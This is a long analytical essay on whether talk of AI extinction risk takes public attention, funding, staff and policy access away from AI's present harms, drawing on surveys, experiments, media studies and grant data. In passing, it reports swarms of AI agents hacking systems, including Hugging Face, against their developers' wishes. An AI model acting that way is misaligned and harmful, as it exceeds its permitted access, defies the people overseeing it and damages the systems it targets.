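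A simpler version of the argument, which doesn't depend on any of the four effects, is that people have limited attention and extinction is gripping, so it takes attention that biased software would otherwise have received. This version can fail in several ways. The extra attention to extinction might come from sport or celebrity news rather than from biased software. Stories about extinction might also make readers curious about AI's other dangers. And even if present harms lose attention, the people who work on them might carry on as before.

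Even if concern about extinction draws attention from present harms, it does not follow that people should stop talking about extinction. That conclusion also requires extinction to be too unlikely to deserve the attention it gets. Someone who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% would probably think the distraction worthwhile.

### Limited space and limited worry

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave the simpler version a theoretical basis in 1988, though they were not writing about AI. They argued that some social problems become famous while others that do as much harm stay obscure because problems compete for space in public arenas, such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, charitable foundations and research communities. Every arena has a limited carrying capacity, since a newspaper has only so many columns and a committee only so many days for hearings.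 Drama and novelty help a problem win a place, and audiences tire of problems they have heard about for too long.

Hilgartner and Bosk described two kinds of competition over social problems. Different problems, such as crime and inflation, compete for attention, and people compete over how to define a single problem. The AI camps compete to define what is dangerous about AI, and in that contest one camp's gain may be the other's loss. But both camps benefit when AI gains attention at the expense of problems like crime and inflation.

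Psychologists have proposed that individuals have a similar limit, a "finite pool of worry", so that someone who becomes more worried about one threat worries less about others. Researchers developed this hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to confirm it, because doubts about climate change grew as people worried about money.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Elke Weber, the psychologist who had applied the idea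 to environmental concern in the 1990s, co-wrote the study.

In Britain, concern about climate change also held nearly steady while discussion of it fell. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

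The period also included Australian wildfires and large climate protests, which may have kept worry high. In an analysis of tweets from 2019 to 2021, however, posts about climate change expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence for the hypothesis as mixed.

People could also eventually worry less about present harms if those harms get less attention. Psychologists at the University of Colorado found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth preventing (CU Boulder, 2020). If that holds for AI, people who rarely hear about wrongful arrests will gradually take them less seriously, even if no headline about extinction changed their minds.

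Extinction and discrimination are also more closely related than a virus and the climate, because both involve AI. In an early presentation of the pandemic research, Sisco (2020) described the result as "worry begets worry" and found that it was partly explained by people seeing the two threats as similar. A reader frightened by a story about runaway AI might therefore become more suspicious of the software that screens job applications. So the theories give little reason to expect talk of extinction to reduce worry about present harms, but more reason to expect it to draw attention from them.

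### An invented example

Even the claim that extinction takes space from present harms is easy to get wrong, because a subject's share of coverage can fall while the number of stories about it rises. Suppose that newspapers print 1,000 stories a month about the dangers of AI, of which 100 concern extinction and 900 concern present harms. A year later they print 3,000, half on each subject, so present harms get 1,500 stories a month. If a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on AI every year changes its priorities in the same way, its hearings on present harms fall from nine to five.

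| | Newspapers, before | Newspapers, after | Committee, before | Committee, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 (10%) | 1,500 (50%) | 1 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
| Present harms | 900 (90%) | 1,500 (50%) | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 10 |

The share going to present harms falls from 90% to 50% in both the newspapers and the committee. Present harms still gain 600 newspaper stories a month, because total coverage grows. The committee's agenda is fixed, so hearings on extinction replace hearings on other topics, and present harms lose four. Newspaper coverage of present harms grows whenever total coverage grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. Their share shrinks here by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), so they gain coverage if the monthly total rises from 1,000 stories to more than 1,800.

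A near-term advocate could answer that 600 extra stories are too few, because present harms would have had 2,700 stories instead of 1,500 if they had kept their 90% share. Whether concern about extinction displaced the other 1,200 depends on why coverage grew. If a new product such as ChatGPT would have tripled coverage anyway, editors gave extinction space that they could have given to discrimination, and the distraction argument is right even though coverage of neither subject fell. If stories about extinction caused the growth, the 1,200 stories would not have been printed without them either. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what editors would otherwise have printed, as well as a count of stories.

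Reports of harm from AI have changed much like the newspaper coverage in the example. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors these reports in the world's news. Its researchers (OECD, 2026) found that the number of reports was rising while their share of all AI-related events stayed about the same, though the OECD says on the monitor's website that the share has fallen. People could therefore argue either that the press is neglecting harm or that it isn't, depending on whether they cite the share or the number.

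### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct test of the distraction argument is a study of readers, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

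The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

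Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they instead asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The coefficient (β) is the difference in average rating, in points on the scale. The p-value is adjusted because anyone who tests many hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi had 69) will find some apparent effects by luck. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

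| Rating | Study and scale | β | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
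| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing extinction. Six of the seven coefficients for present harms are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had reduced readers' concern about those harms, as the distraction argument implies. Only one of the six, from Study 1, is clearly distinguishable from zero, and it suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI's present harms.

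The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi report this result but leave it out of their abstract. The effect is plausible, because a wrongful arrest may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

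In Study 3 the same measure rose slightly. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a small fall but not with one as large as in Study 2. The studies also differed in that half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, whereas people in Study 3 rated all of them. The fall in Study 2 is therefore worth testing again, but the evidence for it is too weak to support the distraction argument by itself.

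In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a similar pattern in a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best.

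Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which the pandemic research suggests is harder to displace than attention. They could not measure the competition for attention, because they chose what everyone read and then asked everyone about present harms, which reminded participants of discrimination and job losses. Outside an experiment, an editor may drop a story about a biased hiring program to make room for one about extinction, and readers may never see the dropped story.

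Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of hearing about extinction for months. The results provide almost no evidence about editors, legislators or funders, who have to choose between subjects. For example, a legislator may have time for only one bill even if they are equally worried about both dangers.

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who regards AI as "normal technology", had made the distraction argument himself. When the paper appeared, he called it a good occasion to admit he had been wrong, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the experiments test, from distraction in the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had not supported the argument about coalitions either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts in Washington despite their reluctance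 to work together.

### Searches, followers and newspapers

Swoboda and colleagues claim that interest in present harms has not fallen, and they rely heavily on an analysis published in late 2023 by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance. Grunewald looked at Google searches since January 2022, focusing on the period after the pause letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring than in the months before. Prominent near-term advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during the period, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan.

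Grunewald then tried to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk on searches for 14 people, organisations and subjects connected with the near-term camp. He measured it in standard deviations, which reflect how much each series usually varies. More interest in existential risk went with more searches for Bender (0.4) and the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3), and with fewer for "copyright" (−0.3) and "AI ethics" (−0.1). For the other ten, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He treated copyright as the only subject that may have lost attention, but his interval for "AI ethics" also lies just below zero.

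These estimates depend on a simple causal model, which assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects searches for both existential risk and the near-term subjects. That cannot be right for Bender, who was in the news that spring for replying to the pause letter, so the same dispute led people to search for both her and existential risk. The model also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, which makes little sense. Grunewald himself called the evidence weak.

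The follower counts have a different problem. Many people may have followed Bender and Whittaker to read their attacks on the long-term camp, so the counts may not measure interest in present harms such as wrongful arrests. Still, if talk of extinction had driven the near-term camp out of public view in 2023, these figures should have fallen, and most of them rose.

Later studies of the news suggest the same thing. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people independently classified 400 sentences about danger published before and after ChatGPT's release. The share in which AI was the source of the danger roughly doubled, from 35% to 64% by one person's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Coverage became much more alarmist, but mainly because of specific abuses such as fraud.

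The broadest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about AI's negative effects, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
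| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The figure for existential risk is much lower than the debate on social media in those years might have suggested. The figures are approximate, because Allaham and colleagues used a language model that often confused similar categories, and they could not read most articles behind paywalls. They also averaged over nearly three years, which could hide a surge in the spring of 2023.

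Their data contain one hint about displacement. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. If covering one risk displaced coverage of another within an outlet, right-leaning outlets should have covered discrimination less. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, found the reverse in an American sample. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. But many of the right-leaning articles complained that AI was biased against conservatives, which is not the kind of discrimination that concerned Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru.

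For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks and 11 as mainly about long-term ones. Both kinds became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more. The sample is very small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified it.

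North American journalists may also be gloomy for reasons unrelated to either camp. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared news from North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the articles' overall negativity. North American news on other subjects was even more negative than its news about AI. The study did not separate extinction from present harms, so it cannot show which of the two the articles warned about.

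Present harms also compete with one another for attention. TIME reported that malicious uses of AI, mostly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022 in incident reports, and that incidents involving deepfake videos had outnumbered those involving driverless cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted such reports into 14 themes and found that some were gaining share of coverage while others were losing it. If editors have become less interested in biased face recognition, deepfake videos are at least as likely a reason as concern about extinction.

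### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

All these media studies end before extinction became a widely discussed subject in September 2026. Jacob Coxon posted a warning on X as he resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

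Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, far more than earlier warnings. Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's announcement of his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, *Fortune*).

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compared the reaction with the response to that summer's hacks by swarms of OpenAI's agents. They wrote that the hacks produced a few headlines and orders of magnitude less coverage than Coxon received. They think this shows that the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns. They consider the warnings sincere but wrong.

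The comparison fits Hilgartner and Bosk's theory well. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people. A scientist who quits because he thinks his employer might kill everyone makes a more dramatic story, especially when senior colleagues say he is right. But the comparison is poor evidence that one story displaced the other. The hacks took place in July and Coxon resigned in September, so his post cannot explain why editors had paid the hacks so little attention for most of the summer.

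The hacks are also an odd example of a neglected present harm, because they involved AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, which the long-term camp has warned about for years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that safety researchers were themselves frustrated that the public had not noticed. The contrast shows that a frightening prediction can attract more attention than a documented event, but it is little evidence of whether concern about extinction took attention from wrongful arrests or low pay.

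Much of the attention Coxon's post drew was probably new. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, only about half a percent of Americans tell Gallup that AI or advancing technology is the country's most important problem, so few of the people who saw the post can have been following the debate about algorithmic bias. Lichtenberg argues that concerns about AI's present effects had made the audience more receptive. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September 64% of people in one survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Axios notes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs and power bills. If Lichtenberg is right, attention to present harms helped the warning about extinction to spread.

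Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. This can happen with true or false claims, so 110 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right.

Concern about extinction probably did displace some other topics where time was limited. Senators who arranged a briefing on AI's dangers that month had limited time for other subjects, and a television programme that interviewed Coxon had to drop another item. Finding out whether present harms lost more attention than that would require counting stories about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions in the weeks before and after September 8 and comparing them with the earlier trend. View counts on X cannot show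 this, because nobody knows what the viewers would otherwise have read.

### The opposite complaint

Some people in the long-term camp think they are the ones losing attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller, modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. Others say the near-term camp has damaged the word "safety". In their account, American conservatives came to associate it with arguments about bias and "woke" software, and stopped listening when people used it to talk about extinction.

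Yudkowsky's complaint has the same structure as the distraction argument and needs the same kind of proof. In the articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, existential risk had a far smaller share of coverage than economic risks or deception. That is consistent with his complaint, but it does not show that attention to other harms reduced coverage of extinction. Editors may have written little about extinction because they doubted the risk, and would have doubted it just as much if nobody had audited face recognition programs. The coefficients that Hoes and Gilardi report don't support the complaint either, because they measure how headlines about extinction affect concern about present harms, not the reverse.

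Some long-term advocates argue that distraction from extinction risk would do more harm than distraction from present harms. They say a halt to AI development would prevent extinction and also delay many lesser harms, whereas a company could remove all bias from its products and still build a machine that nobody can control. But a halt would not address harms from systems already in use. For example, a ban on training more powerful models would not stop the police from using face recognition or free anyone jailed because it misidentified them.

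The Centre for Future Generations recommends that people who want stricter control of AI talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health, because those subjects persuade more people to act. It hopes this will create political demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. Long-term campaigners who take the advice would be deliberately moving attention from extinction to present harms. They may lose little if worry about one danger of AI spreads to others, but a legislator who hears only about jobs could reasonably write a law that covers nothing else.

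## Do they compete for money, staff and access to government?

Competition between the two camps is more likely to be zero-sum over money than over public opinion, because a foundation can spend a dollar only once, while a reader can worry about extinction and wrongful arrests at the same time. Even so, one camp's funding comes at the other's expense only if the same money could have gone to either.

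### Who has more money

The long-term camp is now much richer. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

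Other funders are growing too. The table gives estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
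| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

With several smaller funders, the total comes to about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. These are rough numbers. The estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than its own figure, some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the OpenAI Foundation's share also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

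The near-term camp depends mostly on older American foundations with broad social aims. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched a joint initiative called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The foundations promised the $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, which is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

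Only part of the $500 million will go to the near-term camp. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) explains that most of it consists of grants each foundation makes separately, and that a member qualifies by giving in just one of the five areas. The first grants from the shared fund came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now, Timnit Gebru's DAIR and eight other organisations, and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say in AI. That year, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for one technical laboratory, Redwood Research.

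The shared fund offered its remaining $10 million through an open call in September. Humanity AI (2026) restricted the call to community-led American projects on education, work or culture, and especially invited groups that had never thought they had a role in AI. An established team that audits face recognition for the police would struggle to qualify.

### Did the near-term camp lose grants?

The difference in wealth does not show that one camp took money from the other. A better test is whether the near-term camp's funders gave less after spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement brought existential risk wide attention. Three pairs of funder and recipient have grants from both 2021 and 2023.

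| Grant | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years ($114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over three years ($443,000 a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years ($333,000 a year) | $1.1 million over two years ($550,000 a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years ($100,000 a year) | $350,000 over two years ($175,000 a year) |

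All three yearly rates rose. Ford had also given the Algorithmic Justice League about $200,000 in each of 2019 and 2020, so its increase is smaller than it looks in the table. But DAIR may have ended up with less money, because by November 2023 MacArthur had apparently not renewed a two-year, $1 million grant from 2021.

Ford made its two 2023 grants in August, but foundations often take months to decide, so its staff may have chosen them before the extinction statement appeared. Stronger evidence comes from November 1, 2023, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. The British summit on AI safety, the high point of official interest in existential risk, opened the same day. Humanity AI promised a larger sum two years later. Funders kept supporting the near-term camp, though it might have received still more if nobody had talked about extinction.

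### Could the same money have gone to either camp?

If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped believing in existential risk, they would probably move the money to Coefficient Giving's other large causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, rather than to DAIR. DAIR might not want the money anyway, since its founder considers the philosophy behind their giving dangerous. If the Ford Foundation lost interest in algorithmic bias, it could spend its money on housing, labour rights and many other kinds of inequality.

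Coefficient Giving's growth has not so far come at the expense of its other causes. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, and that the organisation is also expanding its work on health and animals in 2026.

A little of Coefficient Giving's money now goes to subjects that interest both camps. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from the funder worth $10–30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call excludes projects that simply build AI tools for health, and covers risks as well as benefits. A near-term researcher could plausibly win such a grant, but even $30 million is only about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in the year.

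The two camps compete more directly for money from donors who have no settled allegiance. The biggest of these is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Besides its spending on safety, it has given $50 million to 163 American community groups, arts bodies and local news organisations, after a first round of the same size in 2025. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the recipients may use any AI product or none. The grants are meant to help communities explore what AI could do for them, not to fund investigations of AI companies. Still, the foundation could move $50 million from model safety to the study of discrimination without changing its mission, while Ford would find it hard to move money the other way.

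Public research money is open to both camps too. Bo and colleagues argue that funders discourage studies of people by wording their calls for proposals in technical terms, citing OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British institute's Alignment Project as examples. Such studies are also more expensive. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Near-term researchers rely more on these studies, so the same grant pays for less published work.

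### How money becomes staff

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the 2024 paper by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the long-term camp turns its money into influence through practices such as careers advice and prize competitions. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then takes a job building language models. The student realises only later that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and officials think about AI.

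The practices support one another. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon give students a reason to change career, advisers suggest where to go, and grants or prizes pay for their first piece of work. The forums provide readers who already accept the work's premises. The money can come from very few people. In 2022 much of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, and the community survived the closure of his FTX Future Fund when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

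Coefficient Giving's own staff describe much the same process with approval. Asya writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the organisation's team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team's 2023 survey asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named something the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named by 25%, the highest share, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours by 20%, the second highest.

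One of Asya's case studies closely resembles the imagined student. The founder of Apollo Research received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work, got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and paused his doctorate for the MATS training programme. He then started Apollo, which tests AI models for deception.

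The survey can't show how many people the long-term camp took from the near-term one. It left out everyone who had joined a campus group and then gone into something else, and it was partly an evaluation of the team's own grants. In eight of the case studies, people arrived from physics, cognitive science, climate activism or student effective altruism groups, and none describes leaving AI ethics. This is weak evidence that the camps mostly recruit from different places, because Asya chose people whose work she admired.

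The long-term camp competes for experienced staff mainly with the AI industry. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent, and it hopes that employees of leading AI companies will leave to start safety projects. It also says that a shortage of staff time, rather than money, limits its growth. A small ethics institute that needs a machine-learning engineer must now compete with both the companies and the grantees.

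A community that trains, pays and publishes its own members may have too few outsiders to check its work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is too small to describe the field, only one person coded the papers, and nobody applied the same test to AI ethics.

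Both camps' funders also pay for journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that later published a favourable review of a book predicting human extinction. But the grant was for coverage of economic growth, and the outlet also argued for the right to sue AI companies, which many near-term advocates want. Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to train journalists who report on AI.

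### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on the American government. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in *Fortune*, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows who were directly influencing AI policy in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge for about ten weeks and then pays them to spend a year or two at a host organisation. Critics said the network steered Washington towards long-term risks and away from current harms.

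Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 fellows, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. One fellow had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, and another had helped run a government programme of free COVID-19 tests. Some of the fellows who came from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers.

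This answers the charge that a donor was giving the fellows orders, but not the concern about selection. A funder can draw attention to catastrophic risk by paying for more people who already care about it, without telling them what to write. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports Horizon's statement that it does not screen applicants for ideology. But screening would make little difference if most people who hear about the programme belong to the same network.

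The *Examiner* also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress. His concern was reasonable insofar as the fellows worked on policies that interest their funder, but that funder was a foundation, Open Philanthropy, not an AI company. Open Philanthropy did have a financial link to the industry, since it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

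The effect may outlast the grants. Founders Pledge, which recommends the institute to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that all the fellows who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Whether this hurt the near-term camp depends on what the host offices would otherwise have done. An office can accept a free fellow without dismissing anyone, but it may then see less need to hire its own AI expert. Ford or MacArthur could have funded a similar scheme. Comparing the offices' work before and after the fellows arrived would be better evidence of the programme's effect than the number of fellows.

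### Seats at Bletchley

Some kinds of access are limited. The British government invited only about a hundred people to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects tied to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality.

The organisers said they did not mean to belittle bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national laws could deal with them better. This is a sensible way to choose topics for a summit, since an AI that escapes control in one country endangers all the others. But they understated how far present harms cross borders, because a company can sell face recognition to foreign police forces and hire poorly paid workers on another continent to label its data.

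Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that large technology companies dominated a closed event while the workers and communities most affected by AI were left out. This is the near-term camp's best-supported complaint about access, because a seat or session given to one subject was unavailable to another.

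The camp still had powerful allies that week. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued in a London speech that existential threats should include harms people already suffer. She asked whether it is not existential for a pensioner when a faulty algorithm cancels his health cover. President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, dealt with discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities.

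The long-term camp did not keep its advantage. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the agenda gave much more room to investment and economic opportunity, and US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's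 remit.

On paper, the long-term camp gained at the near-term camp's expense. It lost a word it cared about but kept most of its subject matter, and the institute went on to fund alignment research. The near-term camp lost a possible place for its work in the best-equipped public body of its kind.

However, the exclusion seems to have happened because ministers wanted American investment and good relations with a Trump administration that regarded work on bias as political censorship. Pairing "bias" with "freedom of speech" echoed that complaint. Long-term advocates had not campaigned for the exclusion, but they benefited from it, and near-term researchers could fairly hold it against them that so few protested.

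### Ethics and safety teams in companies

Technology companies cut their ethics teams sharply just as existential risk from AI was becoming widely known. In November 2022, Elon Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter eliminated Rumman Chowdhury's machine-learning ethics team. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI.

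Over the same period, companies were hiring people to prevent catastrophe. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Someone who saw only these announcements could easily conclude that companies had replaced ethics work with safety work.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, then less than a year old, in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The newsletter Platformer had reported similar pressure at Microsoft, where an executive told the ethics team that senior management wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers as fast as possible. At both companies the pressure came from the product schedule, and there is no sign that either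 team lost its budget to the other camp.

Safety research has better prospects inside a company than ethics research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company has a commercial reason to employ people who can do it. An ethics researcher is more likely to conclude that a product should not go on sale. This may help explain why safety research recovered at the leading laboratories after each round of departures, while several ethics teams did not.

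### Taking the companies' money

Near-term advocates often refuse company money because of what happened to Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google. They also expect researchers who depend on a company to avoid questions that might upset it, even if nobody tells them to. Some of the near-term camp's own funding comes from the fortune Omidyar made by founding eBay, but he has much less at stake in the regulation of language models than OpenAI does.

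Long-term advocates answer that they need access to the most powerful models and large amounts of computing power, which the companies control. They add that much of their money comes from philanthropists and pays for scrutiny of the companies. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving cited that work as a reason to be proud of its grant.

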